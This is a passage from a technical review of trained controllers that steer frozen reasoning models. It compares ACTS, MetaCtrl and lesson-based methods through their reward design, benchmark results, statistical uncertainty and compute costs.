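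A frozen reasoner can't learn to use guidance better, so its earlier training limits how well it can use it. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three teachers. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap, raising recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 points and success after correct insertions by 8.3 to 8.7 points. This is probably because reinforcement learning, unlike training on correct solutions, exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

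Another option is to train the reasoner on the interventions. Wen and colleagues' CGI system does this, but it requires new training for each reasoner. A developer who keeps the reasoner frozen should at least run both insertion tests before choosing a reasoner, and repeat them after every update. In Li and Goyal's experiments with small, carefully selected training sets, versions of the same model with similar benchmark scores differed widely in how often they recovered.

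## Training a controller on outcomes

A controller can learn which guidance a particular frozen reasoner responds to without anyone labeling the right intervention at each pause. If the training problems have known answers, the developer can run the reasoner under the controller's direction several times, check the final answers, and train the controller to make the decisions from the better runs more often. This method can credit a choice for a benefit that appears many steps later, which Meta-Reasoner's bandit cannot do.

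### How GRPO turns final answers into better decisions

MetaCtrl and ACTS are two controllers that learn this way. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe ACTS in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. Both controllers use a form of GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*.

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, an estimate of how well a run should have gone. Otherwise it would treat every success on an easy problem as a sign of good decisions. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to predict the baseline, often one as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues used the average reward of the group instead. For a controller, one round of training goes as follows:

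1. The controller and the frozen reasoner work on the same problem G times. The controller picks its actions partly at random, so the runs differ.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each run i a reward, Rᵢ.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward to get the advantage, Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄.
4. The update makes the controller's decisions more likely if they came from runs with a positive advantage, and less likely if they came from runs with a negative one.

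The record of a run also contains the reasoner's text. A mask like MERA's leaves those tokens out of the update, because otherwise the controller would also learn to write like the reasoner in successful runs. During training, both Xia and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also had the reasoner always choose its most likely next token, so the differences between runs in a group come from the controller.

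All the decisions in a run get the same advantage, including the bad ones in a successful run. If a controller makes 30 decisions and one of them leads to a wrong answer by telling the model to conclude too early, the other 29 get the same penalty. These errors even out over many runs, since sound decisions also appear in successful ones, but that many runs take a lot of computation. Both teams used eight runs for each of 7,500 problems, so one pass through the data requires 60,000 complete traces. Shao and colleagues also describe a version that rewards each step, which would assign credit more precisely but needs a model that can score steps.

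The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as MERA's training does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this gives extra weight to problems that are almost always solved or almost never solved. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If seven of eight runs are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if four are right, it is 0.5. Dividing by these numbers increases the first problem's weight relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the same seven-to-one split to explain this effect. ACTS and MetaCtrl omit the division.

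*AutoCRAT* (2026) describes how to train a controller without running it during training. The system first collects traces under a fixed set of actions and scores each trace by its correctness minus a penalty for the tokens it uses. The controller then learns to imitate the recorded actions and to prefer the better of two actions in similar situations. This is simpler and more stable, but the controller isn't trained on the situations its own decisions create.

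### ACTS: imitation first, then a budget

The ACTS controller is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. At each paragraph break, it receives the reasoner's latest step and the percentage of the token budget remaining. All the earlier steps and decisions stay in its context. It outputs one of seven strategies and a short steering phrase. The software adds only the phrase to the trace, and the reasoner continues the sentence.

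| Strategy | Purpose | Example of a steering phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | Restate or clarify the problem | "Let me rephrase the problem." |
| Plan | Choose an approach or split the problem up | "First, I need to find" |
| Execute | Carry out a calculation or derivation | "Next," |
| Explore | Try another approach | "Maybe there's another way." |
| Check | Verify or correct earlier work | "Wait, let me verify" |
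| Summarise | Collect the results so far | "So we have" |
| Conclude | End the reasoning and give the answer | "Final Answer" |

These phrases look like the reasoner's own writing, so ACTS doesn't depend on the reasoner following instructions in its trace. But no strategy deletes anything from the reasoner's context, so in the Game of 24, 13 + 9 = 22 would remain there even after "explore".

Xia and colleagues first trained the controller by imitation. Existing traces contain no controller decisions, so the researchers had to infer them. They took 7,500 traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written on mathematics problems, with equal numbers from each length band between 512 and 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-32B labelled the strategy of every step and copied its opening words. After filtering out faulty labels and loops, the researchers had 5,768 traces for training the controller to predict the next strategy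 and phrase.

Xia and colleagues also had to invent the budgets. If each trace's budget equaled its length, every example would end with 0% left, and the controller would learn to conclude only when the budget ran out. They therefore added copies with larger budgets, bringing the total to 17,277 examples. A 4,000-token trace with a 5,000-token budget, for instance, ends with 20% left. When trained without these copies, the controller largely ignored tight budgets, using 11,411 tokens on average when the budget was 2,499.

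Imitation teaches the controller when DeepSeek-R1 tended to check its work or conclude, which may not be when it should have. The second stage therefore uses GRPO, with a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 as the frozen reasoner. The reward is:

R = 1 + α · min(b, 0) if the answer is right

R = −α · |b| if the answer is wrong

Here b is the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the run went over, and α is 0.5. In practice, there is also no penalty for ending within 10% of the budget. Ignoring that margin, a group of four runs might score as follows:

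| Run | b | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, with 30% unspent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Right, but 20% over budget | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, with the budget used up | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, with 60% unspent | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The penalty for unused tokens discourages the controller from ending hard problems early, which it could otherwise do to avoid the penalty for exceeding the budget. When Xia and colleagues removed the penalty for unused tokens, the controller never used more than about 5,800 tokens on AIME 2024, even with a budget of 12,497, and its best accuracy fell from 60.0% to 46.7%.

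However, this reward gives the controller no reason to save tokens within the budget. Suppose the controller could stop with 60% of the budget unspent and an 80% chance of being right. The expected reward would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74. If it used the whole budget and that chance fell to 75%, the expected reward would be 0.75. The controller would therefore do better to continue, although this would waste tokens and make the answer less likely to be right. How many tokens ACTS saves depends heavily on the budget the user sets.

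The table shows results with the training reasoner and with Qwen3-8B, which the controller had not worked with before. The token counts include the controller's own:

| Benchmark | R1-7B alone | R1-7B with ACTS | Tokens | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with ACTS | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 85.2% | −57% | 97.2% | 95.2% | −37% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 60.0% | −37% | 76.0% | 73.3% | −25% |
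| AMC | 83.1% | 79.8% | −43% | 89.2% | 86.7% | −20% |
| OlympiadBench | 59.6% | 58.1% | −51% | 67.7% | 66.5% | −27% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.9% | 46.8% | −48% | 58.8% | 58.6% | −32% |

With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy fell on three benchmarks and rose on two. The fall on MATH-500 is better established than the rise on AIME, since it is 37 problems out of 500, while the AIME gain is 13 more correct answers in 150 attempts at 30 problems. The token budget was tighter on MATH-500, which explains some of the contrast. It was 1,580 tokens, against an average of 4,339 without intervention. On AIME it was 9,997 tokens, against an average of 13,031.

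Xia and colleagues also chose these budgets after trying a range of them on the same test problems. On AIME, accuracy was 51.3% with a budget of 7,498 tokens, 60.0% with 9,997 and 58.0% with 12,497, so the headline figure is the highest of the set. It is safer to say that ACTS matched the reasoner's normal accuracy with about half the tokens. Even that is in doubt, because Wen and colleagues later found that ACTS lowered AIME accuracy under their settings.

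The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, whose accuracy rose from 18.2% to 30.1%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the reasoner alone must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Some of the improvement probably comes from getting it to finish with a usable answer more often.

Most of ACTS's performance comes from imitation. Averaged over the five benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 66.0% with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training, and from 51.0% to 52.1% with the smaller one. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy barely changed (76.2% before and 76.1% after), although token use fell on four of the five benchmarks. The training outcomes came from a single reasoner, so the controller may have learned partly what works for that model.

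The wording of the phrases matters as well as the choice of strategy. When Xia and colleagues took the controller from the imitation stage and replaced each learned phrase with the most common one for its strategy, AIME accuracy fell from 56.7% to 49.3% at the same budget. This may be because the phrases sometimes contain part of the solution. Qwen3-32B was told to extract wording that would fit any question, but in one training example the phrase is "A/B", the start of a calculation that compares two logarithms. Still, a controller with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to contribute much mathematics this way.

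In one problem, the reasoner had to find the smallest multiple of 450 whose digits are all 0 or 1. On its own, it found the right answer, 11,111,111,100, early on, but then miscounted the ones in a smaller number and settled on 10,111,111,100 after 11,178 tokens. With ACTS, it reached the right answer and stopped after 1,948 tokens. According to Xia and colleagues, cases where ACTS turned a wrong answer into a right one accounted for 28% of the tokens saved with this reasoner, and cases where it did the reverse accounted for less than 5%. These percentages don't measure how many right answers ACTS changed to wrong ones, because they are shares of the tokens saved.

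### MetaCtrl: no examples and no budget

Wen and colleagues started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained it with the same 7-billion-parameter reasoner, but left out both the imitation stage and the budget. MetaCtrl has to discover from outcomes alone when to use each of its four actions:

| Action | What the software adds to the trace |
| --- | --- |
| Continue | Nothing |
| Fast think | A request to keep to the essential derivation |
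| Skip think | A request to go to the answer with as little reasoning as possible |
| Stop think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, and a request for a brief conclusion |

MetaCtrl has no backtrack or restart action, so when a reasoner makes a bad first move in the Game of 24, the controller can only hurry it or leave it alone. When Wen and colleagues added a "check" action, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.8% on AMC and from 42.4% to 38.2% on GPQA, and the token savings shrank. A fifth action may be harder to learn from one reward per run, and text instructions to check may also do little for this reasoner.

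The reward compares the length of each right answer with the other right answers in its group:

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

R = 1 + 0.5e if the answer is right, and −1 if it is wrong

L is the number of tokens that the reasoner wrote in the run, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest lengths among the right answers. Suppose three runs give the right answer in 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and a fourth gives a wrong answer in 1,000. The rewards are 1.5, 1.375, 1 and −1, and the advantages are 0.78, 0.66, 0.28 and −1.72. The wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, and even the longest right answer gets a positive advantage. If every run is right, the rewards differ only because of length, so the controller learns to keep reasoning short mainly from problems that the reasoner can reliably solve.

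Because the comparison is within one problem, the user doesn't have to guess how many tokens the problem needs. But the reward can still favour finishing early at the expense of accuracy. A controller that always gets the right answer at the maximum length earns 1. One that finishes at the minimum length but gets a share d of the answers wrong earns 1.5 × (1 − d) − d on average, which is more than 1 when d is below 20%.

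The same calculation for the other rewards that Wen and colleagues tried predicts how strongly each controller shortened the traces. The table averages their results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, with the four other benchmarks being MATH-500, AMC, OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Largest bonus | Haste pays if it spoils less than | Tokens saved | AIME 2024 | Other four benchmarks |
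| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 14% | 32% | 44.0% | 64.9% |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 17% | 49% | 40.7% | 65.2% |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 54% | 56.7% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 59% | 40.7% | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 66% | 30.7% | 54.9% |
| No controller | | | | | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Wen and colleagues chose the third setting because it was the only one that raised accuracy on all five benchmarks. That choice depended on AIME 2024, since the two more cautious settings did slightly better on average on the other four. The AIME result of 56.7% looks doubtful. It equals 17 out of 30, so it could come from a single attempt at each of the 30 problems. Scores such as 40.7% can't come from single attempts, so they must be averages over several. Every altered version of MetaCtrl, including those with a different action list, pause rule or starting model,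 scored between 22.7% and 44.0% on AIME, below the uncontrolled reasoner.

MetaCtrl carried over to reasoners that played no part in its training. Each average below covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and one set of olympiad-level problems:

| Reasoner | Alone | With MetaCtrl | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
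| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 50.3% | 54.1% | −54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

The controller was trained only on math problems, but it also improved programming results. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner improved its accuracy from 38.4% to 42.3% while using 72% fewer tokens.

The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Without a controller, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 85.2% on MATH-500 in these comparisons. It scored 92.6% in Xia and colleagues' tests, where it sampled its tokens and wrote about 50% more. With MetaCtrl it scored 88.0%, which is higher than the first score but lower than the second. Some of MetaCtrl's benefit may therefore come from correcting problems that different settings would have prevented.

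Training mainly taught the controller to intervene less. On the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the untrained controller chose "fast think" 86.9% of the time and "continue" 0.6%. After training, it chose "fast think" 7.6% of the time and "continue" 77.2%. At that rate, it would still add a sentence four or five times in a trace with 20 pauses. The controller also learned to adjust to difficulty, choosing "stop think" for 15.0% of its decisions at the easiest level and 5.0% at the hardest.

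Less hurrying should make traces longer, but Wen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it did. In their training curves, the average length grew from about 1,100 to 1,550 tokens while accuracy on validation problems rose from about 79% to 87%. Elsewhere, they say the same change in behaviour shortened traces by 40% to 49% on the three hardest levels.

Across three reasoners, the trained controller intervened in 31% to 38% of its decisions on GPQA Diamond but only 13% to 21% on AIME, even though the AIME traces contained more pauses. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, and a fixed rule based on length would have intervened more on AIME. Fixed rules for when to pause worked badly. Pausing only at transition words cut AMC accuracy to 47.7%, and pausing every 300 tokens made traces 15% to 187% longer than with no controller. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the controller,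 MATH-500 accuracy stayed at 88.0%, but token savings fell from 43% to 20%.

### Why stronger models made worse controllers

A developer might prefer to skip the training and prompt a strong model to do the job. Wen and colleagues tested five commercial or open-weight models in MetaCtrl's place, with the same four actions and the same 7-billion-parameter reasoner. The accuracy of the reasoner under each controller was:

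| Controller | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.2% | 73.5% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 32.8% |
| MetaCtrl, 4 billion parameters | 88.0% | 74.7% | 56.7% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6% | 68.7% | 36.0% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.0% | 66.9% | 36.7% | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 78.2% | 48.8% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
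| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.4% | 53.0% | 30.0% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 71.4% | 60.2% | not tested | not tested | 30.3% |

With GPT-5.6-Luna in control, the reasoner did worse on all four mathematics benchmarks than alone, though it used 54% to 78% fewer tokens. The prompt prioritized correct answers over short reasoning, but GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.8-Max often chose to shorten the reasoning on difficult problems. Qwen-3.8-Flash failed in the opposite way, more than doubling the length of the MATH-500 traces. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best of the five models in mathematics, and its mix of actions was closest to MetaCtrl's.

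A likely explanation is that a strong model can predict how the solution should end but underestimates how many steps a weak reasoner needs to get there. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model also hurried the reasoner, however, so strength can't be the whole cause. Both models lacked information about how this reasoner behaves after each intervention, which MetaCtrl learned from thousands of practice runs. Including a record of past runs in the prompt might correct some of the bias without training, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

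The menu also put the stronger models at a disadvantage. Three of the four actions make the reasoner hurry, and none lets the controller point out an error. The results therefore show only that a model good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at judging when to shorten another model's reasoning, and leave open how well these models would do if they could write advice or order a backtrack. Even with this menu, four of the five models raised GPQA accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

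*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) describes a system that instead keeps the controllers fixed and trains the model they direct. Each controller is a procedure built from modules, and the model learns to carry out the modules from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because different controllers share modules, the model may learn to work with new combinations of them. This training could help reasoners that reject good guidance, but like CGI it must be repeated for each reasoner.

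### Storing lessons as text instead of weights

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Meta-Reasoning*, propose a way for a controller to improve with experience without any change to its weights. They call it Metacognitive Consolidation. One frozen model plays three roles. The reasoner writes a complete attempt, the monitor reports the first suspicious step, and the controller accepts the answer, patches it or orders a restart with feedback. The system then turns the records of these attempts into written lessons at three levels:

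- A reflection is a short record of one problem, including how many attempts it took and what each role did.
- A micro-lesson condenses the most informative reflections from a batch of problems.
- Meta-knowledge is a general list of advice that the system updates from recent micro-lessons, so old advice gradually drops out.

Before each new problem, the software adds the meta-knowledge and the most relevant micro-lessons to the prompts. Each role has its own set.

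The system works on problems without known answers because it counts a problem as a success if the controller accepts the first attempt, and as a failure if the controller still calls for a restart when the attempts run out. However, a wrong answer that the monitor misses also counts as a success and can shape later lessons. GRPO with known answers would penalize the same run.

The ablations separate the value of the lessons from that of the three roles:

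| Version | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini | TheoremQA, GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | TheoremQA, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoner alone | 72.7% | 44.0% | 84.4% | 54.3% |
| Reasoner with lessons | 80.5% | 50.5% | 90.8% | 59.8% |
| Three roles without lessons | 79.2% | 47.4% | 91.3% | 59.6% |
| Three roles with lessons | 85.1% | 56.0% | 93.1% | 64.9% |

Adding lessons to the three roles raised accuracy by 1.7 to 8.6 points. Over five passes through MATH-500 with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from about 84% to 88%, and the share of decisions to restart fell from 33.1% to 30.8%. Each pass used the same problems, so some of the improvement may come from lessons about problems the system had already seen.

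One of the published lessons suggests that this concern is real. The problem was to find the sum of terms 531, 753 and 975 of a sequence in which each term depends on the previous four. Without lessons, the reasoner miscalculated the fifth term and answered 294. With them, it found that the sequence repeats every ten terms and gave the right answer, 898. The micro-lesson it used covers sequences with four-term, alternating-sign rules and sums of three distant terms, which describes this problem almost exactly. Its advice to look for a repeating cycle and reduce the large index is a solution method, although Zhuang and colleagues say that their system stores knowledge of how to monitor and control reasoning, unlike earlier systems that store solution methods.

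Unlike ACTS and MetaCtrl, this approach does not mainly aim to save tokens. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, it used 1,631 tokens per problem, compared with 625 for an ordinary chain of thought. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons are mostly specific to one kind of task. MetaCtrl's training on mathematics, by contrast, also helped in science and programming. However, written lessons work through an ordinary commercial interface, and a developer who finds a bad one can delete it.

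## Testing whether the controller was worth its cost

A controller can appear to help when the improvement comes from extra computation, a looser token limit or a lucky run. Counting only the reasoner's tokens leaves out the time and hardware that the controller's calls use. A fair test has to keep the reasoner and its settings fixed, count all the time and computation the controller adds, and include enough problems to distinguish a real difference from chance.

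### Comparisons that isolate the controller

The reasoner's settings can change a score as much as a controller does. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on the same software. Changing only the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Hardware also affected accuracy. On AIME 2024, the score of the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1, which served as a reasoner for both ACTS and MetaCtrl, varied by up to 6 points between computing clusters.

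A test of the controller should at least rerun the reasoner without it on the same machines. Wen and colleagues instead took most of their baseline results from two earlier papers and matched their settings to those papers. The scores for the reasoner alone appear to be among the copied results, so part of MetaCtrl's gain could come from differences in hardware or software.

A matched rerun still leaves several explanations open, and each needs its own comparison:

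| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| A controller that pauses the reasoner but always chooses "continue" | Pausing alone changes the answers |
| The same interventions, equally often, at random pauses | Any interruption would have helped |
| A plain token limit that forces an answer | Shorter reasoning is enough |
| More traces and a vote, with the same total computation | The extra computation is enough |

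The ACTS ablations come closest to the random test. Xia and colleagues made the controller follow a random strategy at each pause on AIME 2024. With a budget of 9,997 tokens, the reasoner scored 41.3% using 11,448 tokens. It scored 56.7% using 8,693 tokens with strategies learned by imitation, and 51.3% using 13,031 tokens without any controller. The choice of strategy evidently matters, and badly chosen steering is probably worse than none. But the random version still acted at every pause, so this result provides little evidence about timing. MetaCtrl intervened at 20.9% of its pauses on AIME with this reasoner, so a random version of it should intervene equally often.

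Choosing at random which problems get full reasoning is a useful baseline for a controller that mainly saves tokens. In Xia and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 92.6% with 4,339 tokens, and 78.8% with 730 tokens when the software made it skip its thinking. Giving full reasoning to a random 31% of the problems and none to the rest would use 1,866 tokens on average, the same as ACTS, and score about 83.1%. ACTS scored 85.2%, so its decisions added about 2 points. On AMC, the same calculation gives 67.7% for random choice, while ACTS scored 79.8%, about 12 points higher.

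Neither team compared its controller with a plain token limit, although Dong and colleagues found that such a limit often beats more elaborate stopping rules. Neither team used the saved tokens to generate extra traces and take a vote.

Ma and colleagues have a good way of counting the compute a method uses. They count every generation, step score, confidence estimate, repair and fallback in CoT²-Meta as one call, and give the competing methods the same number of calls. But a generation can run to 2,048 tokens and a scoring call to only 512, so a test should also report the tokens that each model reads and writes.

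### Counting repaired and spoiled answers separately

A change in accuracy reflects the number of answers the controller repaired minus the number it spoiled. A net gain of two problems could mean that it repaired two answers and spoiled none, or that it repaired eight and spoiled six. In the first case the controller is safe but rarely useful, while in the second it might become much better with a higher threshold for intervening.

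Vasudev and colleagues run the system with and without interventions on the same tasks, then count the tasks that failed both times, succeeded both times, were repaired by intervention, or were spoiled by it. The counts help show where the system falls short. In their tests, one agent recovered after 25% of interventions and another after 12%. They estimate that even a perfect predictor of failures would have raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 points, so a better predictor alone would not have fixed the system.

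Xia and colleagues use the same four groups for ACTS but report each group's share of the tokens saved, so there can be many spoiled answers even if their share is below 5%. Suppose the reasoner alone solves 50 of 100 problems. The controller spoils 10 of these right answers, saving 500 tokens on each, and repairs 10 wrong ones, saving 10,000 tokens on each. Spoiled answers then account for 5,000 of the 105,000 tokens saved in these two groups, which is under 5%, although the controller spoiled a fifth of the right answers. Such a difference in tokens saved per answer is plausible because Xia and colleagues found on GPQA that wrong attempts ran much longer than right ones, leaving more tokens to save.

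The analysis implies that ACTS spoiled about as many answers as it repaired. It used the smallest budget at which ACTS matched the reasoner's normal accuracy, and accuracy can be equal only if the two counts are equal. On AIME 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, that budget would be 7,498 tokens, where the score was 51.3% with and without ACTS. Yet repaired answers supplied 28% of this reasoner's savings overall.

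Some of these changes would happen without a controller. If a reasoner has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, two runs without the controller will differ in correctness on about 15. On average, 7.5 answers will look repaired and 7.5 spoiled. If its chance is instead 90% on half of the problems and 10% on the rest, the average is 2.7 of each. A test should compare two runs without the controller and use the number of differences as the baseline.

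*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how a single run can mislead in tests of methods that train a model on its own outputs. One method, based on majority votes, had a net gain with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and net losses with two others. On the same 175 problems, it gained 20 and lost 11 with the first seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third.

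Ruling out rare harm requires a large test. Even if a controller spoils none of the answers the model would otherwise get right, the test needs about 300 such answers to exclude a true rate above 1% with 95% confidence. AIME 2024 could provide right answers to at most 30 different problems.

### How far a score on 30 problems can move

On AIME 2024, MetaCtrl raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is from 15 problems to 17. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays by chance, is:

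√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of problems. The standard error is about nine points, so a 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 32% to 68%.

Testing both versions on the same problems helps, because only problems where their results differ affect the comparison. But even if the controller repaired two answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven half the time. If it repaired six and spoiled four, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time. Reliably detecting a rise of 6.7 points would take about 870 separate problems for each version, or about 350 shared problems if the results differ on a fifth of them.

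Repeating a test reduces the effect of randomness on the overall result. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, after finding that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation of independent runs on 30 problems can't exceed about nine points, so the upper figure is probably a range. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) split 128 attempts at each AIME problem into 16 groups of eight. Average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts still had standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points.

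Xia and colleagues made five attempts at each AIME problem. Averaging the five runs reduces the standard deviation of a score to at most 4.1 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two such averages is at most 5.8. ACTS's gain of 8.7 points is at least 1.5 times that, which is some evidence that ACTS helps. However, the gain is for the best of several budgets tried on the test, and more attempts at these 30 problems can't show how ACTS would do on another 30.

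Traces can differ between runs even with greedy decoding, in which the reasoner always picks its most likely next token and makes no random choices. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch, the set of requests that the software processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one the reasoner picks, and the traces then diverge.

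Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this with the same 7-billion-parameter reasoner in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* They ran it with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, and the length of its answer to a single problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens. If the problems vary independently, the average length over all 30 could shift by about 1,700 tokens from one setup to another, which would distort any claim about token savings. Both variations disappeared with 32-bit numbers. On MATH-500, accuracy varied by only about one point even with BF16.

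Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's output changed from the 58th token onwards when it ran in a batch of eight identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128. A controller that pauses the reasoner changes which requests run together, so it could alter answers even if it always chose "continue".

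### The two results for ACTS

Xia and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 60.0% on AIME 2024 with ACTS. Wen and colleagues reran ACTS with the same reasoner and got 36.7%. That is a gap of seven problems, and it reverses the conclusion, since the reasoner alone scored about 50% in both papers. The tests differed in several ways:

| | Xia and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
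| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with ACTS | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy of the reasoner alone | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Token budget | 9,997 | 5,000 |
| Tokens used with ACTS | 8,200 | 5,909 |
| Reasoner's decoding | Sampled, temperature 0.6 | Greedy |
| Attempts per problem | 5 | Probably 1 |
| Processors | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H20 |

Halving the budget accounts for 17.3 points of the 23.3-point gap, since ACTS scored 42.7% in Xia and colleagues' own run with a budget of 4,998 tokens. The remaining six points amount to fewer than two problems, well within what a change of decoding or hardware can produce.

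Other results fit this explanation. On MATH-500, where the budgets were similar, ACTS scored 85.2% with 1,580 tokens and 85.0% with 2,000. With Qwen3-8B on AIME, it scored 73.3% with 13,755 tokens and 46.7% with 5,000. The GPQA Diamond results fit less well. ACTS scored 46.8% with 4,770 tokens and 40.9% with 4,000, although these budgets were fairly close, so decoding or chance may have mattered more there.

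The smaller budget may have been fair, since it led ACTS to use 5,909 tokens on AIME, about as many as MetaCtrl's 5,899. But it only shows which controller does better with short traces, whereas Xia and colleagues claim that ACTS does well when the user allows longer ones. Even with short traces, MetaCtrl's lead is uncertain. The two versions that scored 40.7% after training with slightly different rewards used 5,013 and 6,261 tokens, and ACTS did about as well, scoring 42.7% with 5,451 tokens. A curve of accuracy against tokens for both controllers, measured on the same machines, would compare them better than either paper's single score.

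### Computation, throughput and waiting time

The controller is also a model, so the computation it uses can offset the savings from generating fewer tokens. Xia and colleagues report that ACTS used about 74% of the reasoner's normal computation with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoners, but about 99% with the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, where the controller cancelled nearly all the savings.

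The 74% estimate is hard to reconcile with the main results. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, ACTS used 37% to 57% fewer tokens, counting the controller's. Even if the larger model had written all of those tokens, the computation would have been at most 63% of normal. The estimate may come from runs with larger budgets, but Xia and colleagues don't say what budget they used for it.

The estimate also counts only the tokens that the models write, but the controller has to read the whole trace. If computation is again taken as proportional to parameters times tokens, reading a token with ACTS's 4-billion-parameter controller takes 57% as much computation as writing it with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner. For a trace half the normal length, reading would add about 29% of the normal computation, enough to cancel the reported saving. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, reading would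 roughly double the total. The effect on time is much smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once.

Xia and colleagues measured throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second across all requests, with eight GPUs for each system. The reasoner alone used all eight, while ACTS used four for the reasoner and four for the controller. On MATH-500, ACTS's throughput was within 1% of that of the reasoner alone with Qwen3-8B and within 11% with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner. DEER, the early-stopping rule, reached only about half the throughput of the reasoner alone, because its repeated trial answers interrupt the processing. If ACTS also saved 57% of the tokens, as in the main results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, the same GPUs would finish about twice as many problems per hour despite the 11% loss.

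High throughput doesn't guarantee a short wait for each user, since a system can be busy with other requests while one trace waits for its controller. Wen and colleagues measured latency, the time from question to answer. In the fairest comparison, MetaCtrl's reasoner and controller shared one GPU, the same hardware that the reasoner had when it ran alone:

| Reasoner and benchmark | Alone | With MetaCtrl | Time saved | Tokens saved |
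| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 31.6 s | 16.0 s | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 74.9 s | 37.8 s | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 81.3 s | 21.7 s | 73% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 45.2 s | 20.8 s | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC | 100.9 s | 48.2 s | 52% | 54% |
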